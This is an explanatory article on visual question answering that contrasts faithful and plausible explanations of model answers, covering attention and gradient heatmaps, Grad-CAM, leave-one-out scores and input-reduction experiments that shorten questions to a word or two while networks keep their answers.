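# Faithful and Plausible Explanations in Visual Question Answering

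## Visual question answering and what an explanation of an answer can get right

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in everyday language about a picture. For example, a VQA system might be given a photograph and the question "What color is the flower?" and answer "yellow". In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed an open-ended form of the task, with no fixed set of questions, and named people with impaired sight among its likely users. They gathered 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs and collected ten people's answers to each question. About 89 percent of the answers are a single word, which makes scoring easy. A system's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it. If fewer did, it earns a third of the credit for each person who gave it.

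A one-word answer doesn't show how a model reached it. If a model answers "yellow" when asked the color of a flower, the answer might come from the petals, from a yellow wall behind them, or from a tendency to answer "yellow" whenever a question mentions flowers. Researchers have built many kinds of explanation to show where answers come from, and an explanation can succeed in one respect but fail badly in another.

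### How the systems produce an answer

The VQA networks of 2016 to 2018 were classifiers that picked an answer from a fixed list. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) describes a typical one, built at Google. An image network turns the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid with a vector for each cell, and a language network turns the question into another vector. The system then computes weighted averages of the cell vectors, with weights that depend on the question, and passes the result to a classifier that scores the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Those 3,000 cover 92 percent of the answers in the validation set, and the network cannot give any others.

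The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If answer *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all answers *j*. The model's confidence is the probability of its top answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave the flower question to a network of Kazemi and Elqursh's design, which answered "yellow" with a confidence of 0.827. The other answers shared the remaining 0.173.

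It is easy to read too much into a model's confidence in its answer. Kazemi and Elqursh show the probabilities for one photograph and the question "What color is the ball?": 0.33 for "red and white", 0.19 for "white and red" and 0.01 for "red, white". These are three wordings of the same answer, and their total probability is 0.53, well above the 0.33 for the top wording. More fundamentally, Feng and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor guide to how uncertain a network should be, since networks are often very confident about inputs that are meaningless to people.

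The usual VQA system in 2026 is a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text as input and writes text. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) lists VQA, instruction following and visual reasoning as tasks on which VLMs have made substantial progress. A VLM generates text one piece at a time, computing probabilities for each next piece, so it doesn't need a list of possible answers. It can reply "yellow" or "a pale yellow, almost cream" and then, on request, write a paragraph about why.

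### Heatmaps, deletions and sentences

A post-hoc explanation is produced after the answer, either by a separate method or by the model itself. Many are heatmaps, which color the words of the question or the regions of the image according to an importance score, also called an attribution. The easiest heatmap to make uses attention, the question-dependent weights that the network puts on the grid cells. The network has already computed these weights, so a researcher only has to draw them over the photograph.

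Another kind of score uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) computed the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each pixel and each word, and treated the inputs with the largest gradients as the most important. For the image, they used guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, which produces sharper pictures.

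Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a later stage of the image network, on a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. The method takes the score *y* of one answer, before softmax, and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every map. It averages the gradients over each map *A*ₖ to get that map's weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero: heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ). The heatmap shows roughly which places push that answer's score up.

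The method works for any answer on the list, including ones the network did not give. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA network "What color is the firehydrant?" about a red hydrant with a yellow top. The heatmap for "red" covered the lower body, the one for "yellow" covered the top, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

Leave-one-out scores come from actually deleting something. To score a word, the experimenter removes it, runs the network again and records the loss of confidence:

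importance of a word = confidence with the full question − confidence without that word

If deleting "color" lowered the flower network's confidence from 0.827 to 0.427 (an invented figure), "color" would score 0.4. Goyal and colleagues scored question words this way, and scored parts of images by covering one cell of a 16-by-16 grid at a time with a gray patch. This takes one run of the network per word or cell. For words, Feng and colleagues used a gradient approximation that takes one forward and one backward pass, and it selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive method. Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter only in combination, so Feng and colleagues kept deleting words, a procedure they call input reduction. Their network still answered "yellow" when only "flower?" was left.

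These methods often disagree about the same network. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, ranked the objects in each image by importance in three ways and checked how often the objects that human annotators had marked as relevant ranked highest. Even on questions where the network's answers behaved as if they depended on the relevant objects, the match was 60.9 percent for attention, 29.8 percent for leave-one-out and 10.4 percent for Grad-CAM. The same things drove the network's answers in all three cases, so at most one of the rankings can be the right order of importance, unless "importance" means something different for each method.

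In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) made an early distinction between two kinds of written explanation, using a network that identifies birds. An introspective explanation describes the network's computation, for example that this is a western grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification cites visible evidence, such as the bird's red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because they thought people who know nothing about computer vision might find them more useful.

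Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, added written justifications to VQA. Their system first answers the question, then a second component uses the image, question and answer to write a sentence justifying the answer. This component was trained on 31,536 sentences in which people had justified correct answers. The flower question would probably not have been included, since the researchers looked for questions that a child under nine could not answer. They did so because people struggle to justify simpler answers, such as that a banana is yellow, without just repeating them.

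A VLM doesn't need a second component to explain its answers. The user asks for an answer and then, in the same conversation, for the reason. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes its reasons before its answer, so the answer can at least depend on them.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is the standard source for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, on which most of this field relies. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator trained on human explanations, which is what Park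 and colleagues built. The training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would write, but does not guarantee that they match what happened in the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a critic will always find some input on which it does not match the model. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs.

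Suppose the flower's yellow petals fill most of the photograph, and the network took a shortcut by ignoring every word except "flower" and returning the image's dominant color. Nobody has shown that Feng and colleagues' network did this, but the shortcut is realistic. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a VQA network that behaves in much the same way. Asked for the color of a small object such as a soda can, it may name the most prominent color in the scene, even when there is no soda can in the picture. The following four explanations of "yellow" are all about this assumed computation.

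| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The answer came from the yellow petals, which fill most of the picture." | "It read only the word 'flower' and named the main color." |
| **Unfaithful** | "It found the flower that the question asks about and checked the color of its petals." | "It answered yellow because the background is out of focus." |

The faithful and plausible explanation is correct but incomplete, because it omits that the network neglects the question. A graded notion of faithfulness allows for such gaps. Shown a new photograph of one small yellow flower in a green meadow, the network would answer "green". Someone who believed the implausible but faithful explanation would expect this answer, while someone who believed the plausible but unfaithful one would expect "yellow" again.

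### Intelligible, useful, and true to the picture

Plausibility is easily confused with intelligibility. An explanation is intelligible if a person can understand what it says about the model, even if it gives a bad reason for the answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts a similar definition of interpretability, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. "It read only the word 'flower' and named the main color" is intelligible, but it describes a very bad way to answer a question. The remark about filter 2, by contrast, may be accurate and still mean nothing to most people. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the only fully faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could understand.

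Much of the literature does not distinguish between an explanation being understandable and its being convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and utility, and describes plausible explanations as ones that "appear understandable to users". By that description, the shortcut explanation would count as plausible, although hardly anyone would accept it as a good reason for saying "yellow". The distinction matters because a faithful report of bad reasoning should be understandable without being convincing.

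Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is about what people can do with an explanation, so measuring it requires an experiment in which they perform a task. Chandrasekaran et al. asked people to predict what a VQA network would answer and whether it would be right. He et al. asked people who could not see the picture to judge whether an answer was correct. Better performance on such a task does not show that the explanation was faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a fictional system. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every heatmap would misrepresent what the model relied on.

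Visual fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the image. To measure it, He et al. use a language model to turn the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, and a VLM to check each detail against the image. The score is the share of details that pass. In their example, a VLM answers that it is noon in a photograph taken in the afternoon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The clock is there, but the shadows do not support the claim, so the explanation scores 0.50.

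An explanation can score a perfect 1.0 for matching the image and still be unfaithful, as when a VLM lists the flower's real petals, stem and leaves but used none of them to reach its answer. It can also fail this check and be faithful, if the model relied on a detail it had hallucinated. Some papers also call a match with the image "faithfulness", so it helps to check what an explanation is supposed to be faithful to. For example, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses "Explanation Faithfulness" for a score of whether an explanation fits an edited image.

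### Why people's approval cannot establish faithfulness

Two networks might both answer "yellow", one by finding the flower and the other by the shortcut of naming the image's dominant color. If both answers come with the explanation "because the flower's petals are yellow", a person rating the explanations sees the same picture, question, answer and sentence in both cases, and so has to give the same rating. The sentence describes the first network's computation fairly well and the second's badly, but the rating can't reflect this difference because the rater never sees the computation.

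Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they object to measuring faithfulness against human-annotated correct answers and reasons. Such annotations record what a model should do, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to report what the model did.

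Early VQA studies show how human comparisons can mislead. Park and colleagues had judges compare generated explanations with human-written ones, using only cases where the model had answered correctly. That is a reasonable test of plausibility, but it leaves out the model's errors, where a convincing explanation does the most harm. Goyal and colleagues compared their image heatmaps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation had a rank correlation of 0.292 with the human maps, compared with 0.173 for heatmaps made by covering cells of the image with gray patches (two people's maps correlate at 0.623). But the gray-patch method, unlike guided backpropagation, changes the input and records how the network responds, so its lower score may only mean that the network does not use images the way people do.

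Raters' approval of an explanation can be some evidence that it is faithful if the model usually bases its answers on good reasons, because explanations that cite good reasons will then usually be faithful. But ratings cannot establish how often a model's reasons are good, so researchers first have to find that out by other means. Approval is also weakest as evidence for models that take shortcuts, which are the models researchers would most want to identify.

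The other way to test an explanation is to change the model's input. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and experimenters can test what that claim implies. Two measures they can use are sufficiency, which is how the model's confidence changes when only the important parts remain, and comprehensiveness, which is how it changes when those parts are removed. Passing such a test doesn't prove the claim. Ding and colleagues say that passing their own test means only that it detected no inconsistency. A failure is more informative. If a heatmap ranks "color" above every other word in the flower question, deleting "color" should considerably reduce the network's confidence in "yellow", which anyone who can run the network can check.

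## How deleting question words tests what a model relies on

Feng and colleagues deleted the words that a heatmap ranked lowest, rather than the word it ranked highest. If the lowest-ranked words are unimportant, deleting them should not change the answer, and the remaining words should be the ones the model used to reach it. For "What color is the flower?" most people would expect something like "color flower" to remain, not just "flower?".

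The classic word-deletion experiments on VQA date from 2016 to 2020 and tested small classifier networks. Researchers have so far run only looser versions of these tests on VLMs.

### Input reduction step by step

Write a question as a list of words x = x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let f(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to answer y when it reads x together with the image. Take y to be the network's top answer to the full question. In symbols, the leave-one-out score of word i is then

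g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ is the question without that word. The score is negative if the network gains confidence without the word.

Every deletion calls for a fresh set of scores, so cutting a ten-word question down to one word would take 54 runs of the network (10 + 9 + … + 2). The gradient shortcut avoids most of them. A network reads each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding eᵢ, and deleting the word is roughly like shrinking that vector to zero. If confidence changed in a straight line along the way, the total loss would equal the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

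g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

Networks don't behave like straight lines, but the approximation was close enough for this purpose. The rest of the procedure is a loop:

1. Run the network on the image and the full question, and record its top answer.
2. Score every word that is still in the question.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the network again.
4. If the top answer is still the recorded one, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

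The image stays the same throughout, and the recorded answer is the network's own, whether or not it is correct. The stopping rule keeps that answer unchanged, so the network is necessarily as accurate on reduced questions as on full ones, and we learn nothing about the network from this match. The rule also doesn't depend on confidence. The probability of "yellow" could fall from 0.8 to 0.1 without ending the loop, as long as no other answer overtook it. The informative results are therefore how short the questions get and how confident the network remains.

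A loop that always deletes the single lowest-scoring word can stop too early, because deleting that word might change the answer when deleting the second-lowest would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several shortened versions of a question at once and may delete any of the *k* lowest-scoring words at each step. They set *k* to five, since wider beams gave comparable results, and narrowed the beam as the question shrank. For a question that currently has L words, the width is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it reaches five only when the question has at least eight words. The five-word flower question gets a beam of two for the first deletion and one after that, so for short questions like this one the search is barely wider than the simple loop.

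This table shows how the flower question might shrink. Feng and colleagues give only the first and last rows. The order of the deletions and the three middle confidences are invented.

| Words left | Confidence in "yellow" | Next word to go |
|---|---|---|
| what color is the flower | 0.827 | the |
| what color is flower | 0.83 (invented) | is |
| what color flower | 0.82 (invented) | what |
| color flower | 0.80 (invented) | color |
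| flower | 0.819 | |

The two real confidences come from the paper's figure that introduces the example. A later figure, which compares networks before and after retraining, shows the same question reduced to the same word, but with confidence rising from 0.847 to 0.918. In both figures, the network's confidence in "yellow" is about the same with one word as with five.

### What remained of the questions

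The flower is a typical case. Across the VQA validation set, the reduced questions averaged 2.30 words, and many had only one. The network's confidence was, if anything, slightly higher on the reduced questions than on the full ones. Feng and colleagues ran the same procedure on two text tasks with other networks. The average length after reduction was 2.27 words in reading comprehension, where the network finds the answer to a question in a passage, and 1.50 words in textual entailment, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence fell slightly on both tasks.

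The paper's appendix has more VQA examples, all of them questions that the network answered correctly:

| Full question | Words left | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| what is the man riding | man riding | elephant |
| are there any clouds in the sky | are clouds | yes |
| what color is the skiers backpack | color | black |
| do this take batteries | batteries | yes |
| are the giants playing | are | yes |
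| if the man steps forward, will he fall onto the track | if the fall the | no |

Some of these remnants keep more of the question's meaning than others. "Man riding" is close to what a person taking notes might write down. "Color" indicates what kind of answer is wanted but not which object the question is about. "Are" and "if the fall the" give no clue to what was asked. People who saw only the reduced questions answered far fewer correctly than people who saw the full ones.

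Feng and colleagues find it strange that leave-one-out heatmaps usually highlight words that look sensible to people, while input reduction, which applies the same scores repeatedly, often ends with words that look like nonsense. They offer two explanations, one about confidence and the other about the heatmaps themselves.

### Confidence on inputs that make no sense

Maximum likelihood training raises the probability that the network assigns to the right answer for each training question. Those questions are complete, so this doesn't train the network to be less confident when its input is a photograph and the single word "are". In principle the network could spread its probability evenly over its 3,000 possible answers, but no training example had that as the target.

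Researchers had already seen this in image recognition, where a network can detect an object in pure noise with high confidence. Such inputs are called "rubbish examples". A person would say that they belong to no category, yet the network assigns them to one with high probability. Feng and colleagues argue that input reduction turns a valid question into a rubbish example one word at a time, and that one can often see when this happens. Their clearest case comes from reading comprehension. The passage reports that the Panthers used San Jose State's practice facility before the Super Bowl and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The network predicts where the answer starts and where it ends, with a separate confidence for each.

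| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Next word to go |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
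| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The first word deleted, "Broncos", is the only one that distinguishes the two teams. Without it, San Jose State is as good an answer as Stanford, but the network still picks Stanford with almost the same confidence. Its confidence drops only at the last step, when "Where" is deleted.

A leave-one-out heatmap of the full question would leave "Broncos" pale. Feng and colleagues argue that such a heatmap is accurate because the network gave the word almost no weight, and that the fault is in the network. A user might still blame the heatmap, since any person would call "Broncos" essential. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the pale "Broncos" is faithful but implausible. It is also useful because it exposes the problem before anyone deletes a word. But the network's low reliance on an important word may show up only after several other words have been deleted,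 and in that case a heatmap of the full question won't reveal it.

Stopping training sooner would not have helped with the overconfidence, even though networks tend to make their probabilities more extreme late in training without getting more answers right. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of the reading-comprehension network saved after every pass through the training data, and the early copies gave similar results. A standard correction for overconfidence, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax step, doesn't help either. It lowers confidence for sensible questions as well as for "flower?", so it doesn't help the network distinguish between them. Feng and colleagues had more success retraining the network to give low-confidence predictions on reduced questions.

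### Heatmaps that change after a harmless deletion

The second explanation is that a word's importance depends on which other words are present. Feng and colleagues give another example from reading comprehension, a question about which company won a free advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks. In the leave-one-out heatmap, "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step of the reduction but the least important at the third, so the procedure deletes it. Between those steps, the procedure removed only one word, which had the lowest score, and the network's answer stayed the same.

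A little algebra shows what has to be going on. Take two words, i and j, and ask how much the score of word i changes when word j disappears. With every f standing for the confidence in the original answer, the change is

g(xᵢ | x) − g(xᵢ | x₋ⱼ) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x without both)

If the network simply added up a contribution from each word, the right-hand side would be zero for every pair of words and the heatmap would never change. Feng and colleagues warn that this weighted-sum picture, which a heatmap suggests, is wrong for any network that combines words in more complicated ways, including the VQA network. They call the problem second-order sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the input hardly affects the answer but greatly affects the explanation.

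The same algebra limits what anyone can conclude from a reduced question. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.9 when a question contains "cars", "lights" or both, and 0.2 when it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the confidence at 0.9. If input reduction then deletes "lights", the score for "cars" rises to 0.7. The reduced question, "cars", doesn't prove that the network makes no use of "lights", since "lights" alone would have produced the same confidence. A reduced question is a set of words that is enough, together with the image, to keep the answer. Other sets may also be enough, and beam search often found several equally short reductions of the same question. So "flower?" reveals a flaw, that the network can do without "color", but it doesn't show that "color" had no influence in the full question.

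This limits how well a heatmap of the full question can explain an answer, because the heatmap can be correct about the effect of deleting each word alone and still show very little about the effect of deleting two together.

### Half a question, or one word of it

Two other groups deleted words from VQA questions without recomputing scores at every step. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) fed three networks the beginnings of questions, adding words from left to right, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. One network had no attention mechanism, another used attention on both the image and the question and led the public ranking in June 2016, and the third had won that year's VQA Challenge.

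| Network | Accuracy with full question | Same answer at half the question | Share of full accuracy at half the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 54.13% | 40% | 68% |
| Attention on image and question | 57.02% | 49% | 74% |
| Challenge winner | 60.36% | 45% | 67% |

Their examples show whether the answer stabilizes as the network receives more of the question. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?" the network without attention answers "umbrellas" after "What", "shadow" after "What type" and "kite" after "What type of". It switches to the correct answer, "grass", at "What type of surface" and keeps it for the rest of the question. For "Where is the light fixture in the photo?" it gives the correct answer, "bathroom", after "Where is the", but then changes to "counter", "on left" and finally "window" as it receives more words.

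Agrawal and colleagues describe this as jumping to conclusions, but the grass example seems reasonable. Someone looking at a man on a lawn could also answer after "What type of surface". English questions tend to put the question word and often the subject first, so the second half may add little, and a network that settles on an answer early has not necessarily missed anything. Early answers to yes/no questions are harder to justify. On these, the network with attention on image and question settled after the first few words, which are often just "Is there a", and its accuracy at that point was already as high as with the full question.

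They also deleted words by part of speech. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest. Among yes/no questions, adjectives mattered most, as they should in questions like "Is the cup empty?"

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a network of the same design as the one behind the flower example. They scored words with integrated gradients, a method that starts from an uninformative input, here the image with an empty question, and moves to the real input in small steps, adding up gradients on the way. If x′ is the empty question, x the real one and F the probability of the answer, the score of input i is

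IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the answer's probability with the full question and its probability with an empty one. So the method divides a known total among the words, which a gradient taken at a single point doesn't do.

The researchers listed the words that most often got the top score, deleted every other word from every question, and measured accuracy as they let more words back in. The list began with "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The network kept more than 50 percent of its original accuracy when "color" was the only word allowed, but it kept 44.3 percent with completely empty questions, so the word accounts for only a small part of the 50 percent. The original accuracy was 61.1 percent, which means the network scored about 27 percent with empty questions and a little over 30 percent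 with only "color" allowed. A question that doesn't contain "color" is empty under this rule, so the whole gain must come from questions that do.

It is less clear what the 44.3 percent means. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the network relies largely on the image. Agrawal et al. got nearly the same result for their network without attention, which had 24 percent accuracy without a question and 54 percent with one, but they concluded that VQA models depend far more on the question than on the image. They based this on a different comparison, in which adding the question to the image alone changed many more answers than adding the image to the question alone. Some of the 44.3 percent may also depend on neither input, because a network that always answers "yes" will get some answers right on any dataset with many yes/no questions.

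Swapping words shows more directly what the network neglects. The network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast they were speaking. Mudrakarta and colleagues then replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Swapping avoids one weakness of deletion because the altered question is still a full sentence, even if it is absurd.

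The network was still very sensitive to wording in general, however. Adding "in not many words" before each question lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 32.5 percent, while adding "tell me" lowered it only to 51.3 percent. The first phrase contains "many", a word that normally appears in the network's input when the question is about numbers.

Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that generic words determine the type of answer (a color, a number, yes or no) and that the network then picks the answer of that type that best fits the image. This would explain much of the behavior on reduced questions, and patterns in the data favor such a strategy. Agrawal and colleagues note that "What covers the ground?" appears in the dataset only with pictures of snow, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures. A network that has learned such patterns can often answer from a fragment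 of the question. They add that this behavior is in a sense correct, since the training objective rewards capturing the dataset's statistics.

Patterns in the data can explain why a network guesses "yellow" when given only "flower?", but not why it is confident. "Flower?" could be what remains of a question about number, species or whether there is a flower at all. A good guesser would therefore be less sure of "yellow" than with the full question, but Feng and colleagues' network was not. Explaining its confidence still requires their account of overconfidence.

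### A network that could answer "unanswerable"

Not every VQA network of the period kept the same answer when question words were deleted. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried input reduction on Pythia, which had won a 2018 challenge based on the VizWiz dataset. VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. Many of the photographs are unsuitable or don't fit the question, so "unanswerable" is often the correct answer, and Pythia learned to give it.

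Removing about half the words lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53 percent to about 46 percent and raised the share of questions it labeled unanswerable from 58 to 72 percent. Feng and colleagues' stopping rule prevents accuracy from falling, so Halbe must have kept deleting words after answers changed, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Halbe interprets the increase in "unanswerable" answers as a sign of robustness. This seems fair at first, since a model missing half the question should give that answer.

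Other results in the same paper weaken the case. Putting "answer this for me" in front of an intact question made Pythia answer "unanswerable" to 82.66 percent of the questions, more than when half the words were missing. A longer combination of harmless phrases raised the figure to 97.06 percent. So "unanswerable" seems to be Pythia's response to any question that looks unusual, whether or not it lacks information. It was also the easiest default, since it was already the answer to 58 percent of ordinary questions. Still, a network that has an answer meaning "I can't tell", and enough training examples where that answer is right, doesn't keep answering "yellow" as words are deleted, as the flower network did.

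### What is known about vision-language models

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated input reduction on a VLM. Nobody has reported how short a question to a current VLM can get before the answer changes, or how confident the model is by then, so the old averages of one to three words can't be assumed to hold for today's systems. Several recent studies do remove or change parts of the question, however, and some of their results resemble the earlier findings.

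The closest match to the empty-question test comes from Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*. Their benchmark has 2,366 questions about images from Polish life and culture. They took the question away and left the image, together with the answer options if there were any, in tests of models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The effect depended almost entirely on the format:

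| Question format | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 45.26–65.94% | 39.50–55.99% |
| Yes or no | 76.89–83.89% | 45.38–53.08% |
| Open-ended | 42.45–64.51% | 0% |

The multiple-choice row is remarkable because the scoring is strict. A model gets credit only if it picks the right option in every rotation of the list, and random guessing would succeed 0.38 percent of the time. Kołos and colleagues had even revised questions that models often got right without seeing the question text. Apparently, models can still often infer the answer from the image and the options, because one option fits the picture best.

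The zero for open-ended questions is weak evidence that the model relies on every word of the question. With the question deleted, the model gets only an image and no instructions, while the scoring expects one specific word or phrase in correct Polish. The zero does show how much the older networks benefited from their format, because a classifier given an empty question must still pick one of 3,000 common answers, and some of those picks will be right.

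Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, found something similar for multiple-choice questions about videos. They blanked out the question for six models on four benchmarks. Accuracy rose in nine of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest fall was 13 percentage points. They used only 50 or 60 questions per benchmark, so one question changes accuracy by about two points and small differences mean little. Some of the models were also close to chance even with the question included. But VideoLLaMA3, one of the stronger models, lost only six to eight points. Pollard and Wray conclude that the task is often closer to matching a video with a text than to answering a question. When they added ten more wrong options, removing the question lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 18 points on one benchmark but only six on another.

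Models can also differ a great deal on the same material. *MUCAR* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous texts and images, includes a test that removes the question but keeps the image and an accompanying text. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 63.84 to 55.58 percent, while InternVL2.5 fell from 60.20 to 21.41 percent, so testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Unlike these tests, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed single words, but it tested eight language models on questions without images. It deleted words by grammatical class, starting with function words such as articles and prepositions, until at most 15 nouns and numbers remained. Accuracy fell as more words were deleted, to single-digit percentages in the worst cases. Most of the commercial models also wrote longer replies to the shortened questions. When only the function words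 were deleted, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per question and produced 18 more.

Deleting all verbs from a math problem removes some words that any solver needs, whereas input reduction removes only words that a particular model can do without. A model could do badly when verbs are deleted and still give the same answer when input reduction cuts its questions to two words. The verb-deletion experiment therefore can't show that current models depend on the words in a question in a way that older networks didn't.

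In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) show on text that a search of the second kind is possible with current models. They shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asks a model to translate programming instructions into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software testing method that splits the text into pieces, tries keeping just one of them, then tries dropping each in turn, and then repeats the process with smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the output. The method needs no gradients or probabilities, so it would also work on a closed VLM. Its stopping rule is stricter than that of the simple loop, which stops as soon as deleting the lowest-scoring word changes the answer.

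On average, Alfageeh and colleagues could delete 65.3 percent of the characters in the examples without changing the six models' formulas. The figure ranged from 38.4 percent for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to 87.3 percent for a Llama model with 70 billion. The remaining text was mostly labels and logical expressions rather than ordinary prose. It makes more sense than "did practice Super?", but the comparison is loose. A question is the task itself, while worked examples only illustrate a task, and a capable model may need little illustration.

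Unusual wording and missing information may also still cause trouble for VLMs. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant modifiers to questions usually made three VLMs perform worse, much as harmless phrases did with the older networks. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 48.0 percent on vague questions from Korean internet users and 57.6 percent when the questions were rewritten to spell out what the users meant. However, the rewritten questions also described parts of the image, which may account for some of the gain. *VisionTrap* (2025) found that VLMs tend to answer confidently even when a visual question has no answer, which at least resembles the overconfidence that Feng and colleagues described.

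Anyone who repeats input reduction on a VLM will first have to decide what counts as the same answer, because the VLM may write "yellow", "it's yellow" or a paragraph describing the flower. It may also respond to "flower?" with a clarifying question, and the experimenter would then have to count that as a changed answer and stop deleting words.

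## What people understand of reduced questions

Someone who reads "If the fall the" next to the photograph has more information than someone who sees it in a table, where it looks meaningless. Feng and colleagues therefore gave reduced inputs to crowd workers in two experiments. One measured how well people could answer from them, and the other tested whether people preferred them to the words left after random deletion.

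### Answering from the remaining words

For each of their three tasks, the researchers took 200 examples that the network had answered correctly and shortened them with input reduction. One group of workers saw the full inputs and another saw the reduced ones. Both groups still saw, unaltered, the photograph in VQA, the passage in reading comprehension, and the first of the two sentences in textual entailment.

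| Task | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |
| Reading comprehension | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| Entailment: second sentence follows | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| Entailment: neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| Entailment: sentences conflict | 76.20 | 60.60 |

The reading-comprehension figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

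The network would score 100 in every cell, because the sample contains only questions it answered correctly and input reduction preserves its answers. This makes comparing people with the network a little unfair to people. The two groups of workers can be compared fairly, and their accuracy on VQA differs by 35.5 percentage points. If each question counts as one independent right-or-wrong answer per group, the 95 percent margin of error is about nine points, so chance can't explain the drop.

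In reading comprehension, input reduction shortened "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", while the network's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People unsurprisingly did badly on questions like that. The entailment results are more varied. When the first sentence was "a man in a black shirt is playing a guitar", input reduction cut the second, "the man is wearing a blue shirt", to "blue", and a person can still guess that blue conflicts with black. But it cut "There are vehicles", which follows from "trucks racing", to "are", which gives no hint that anything follows.

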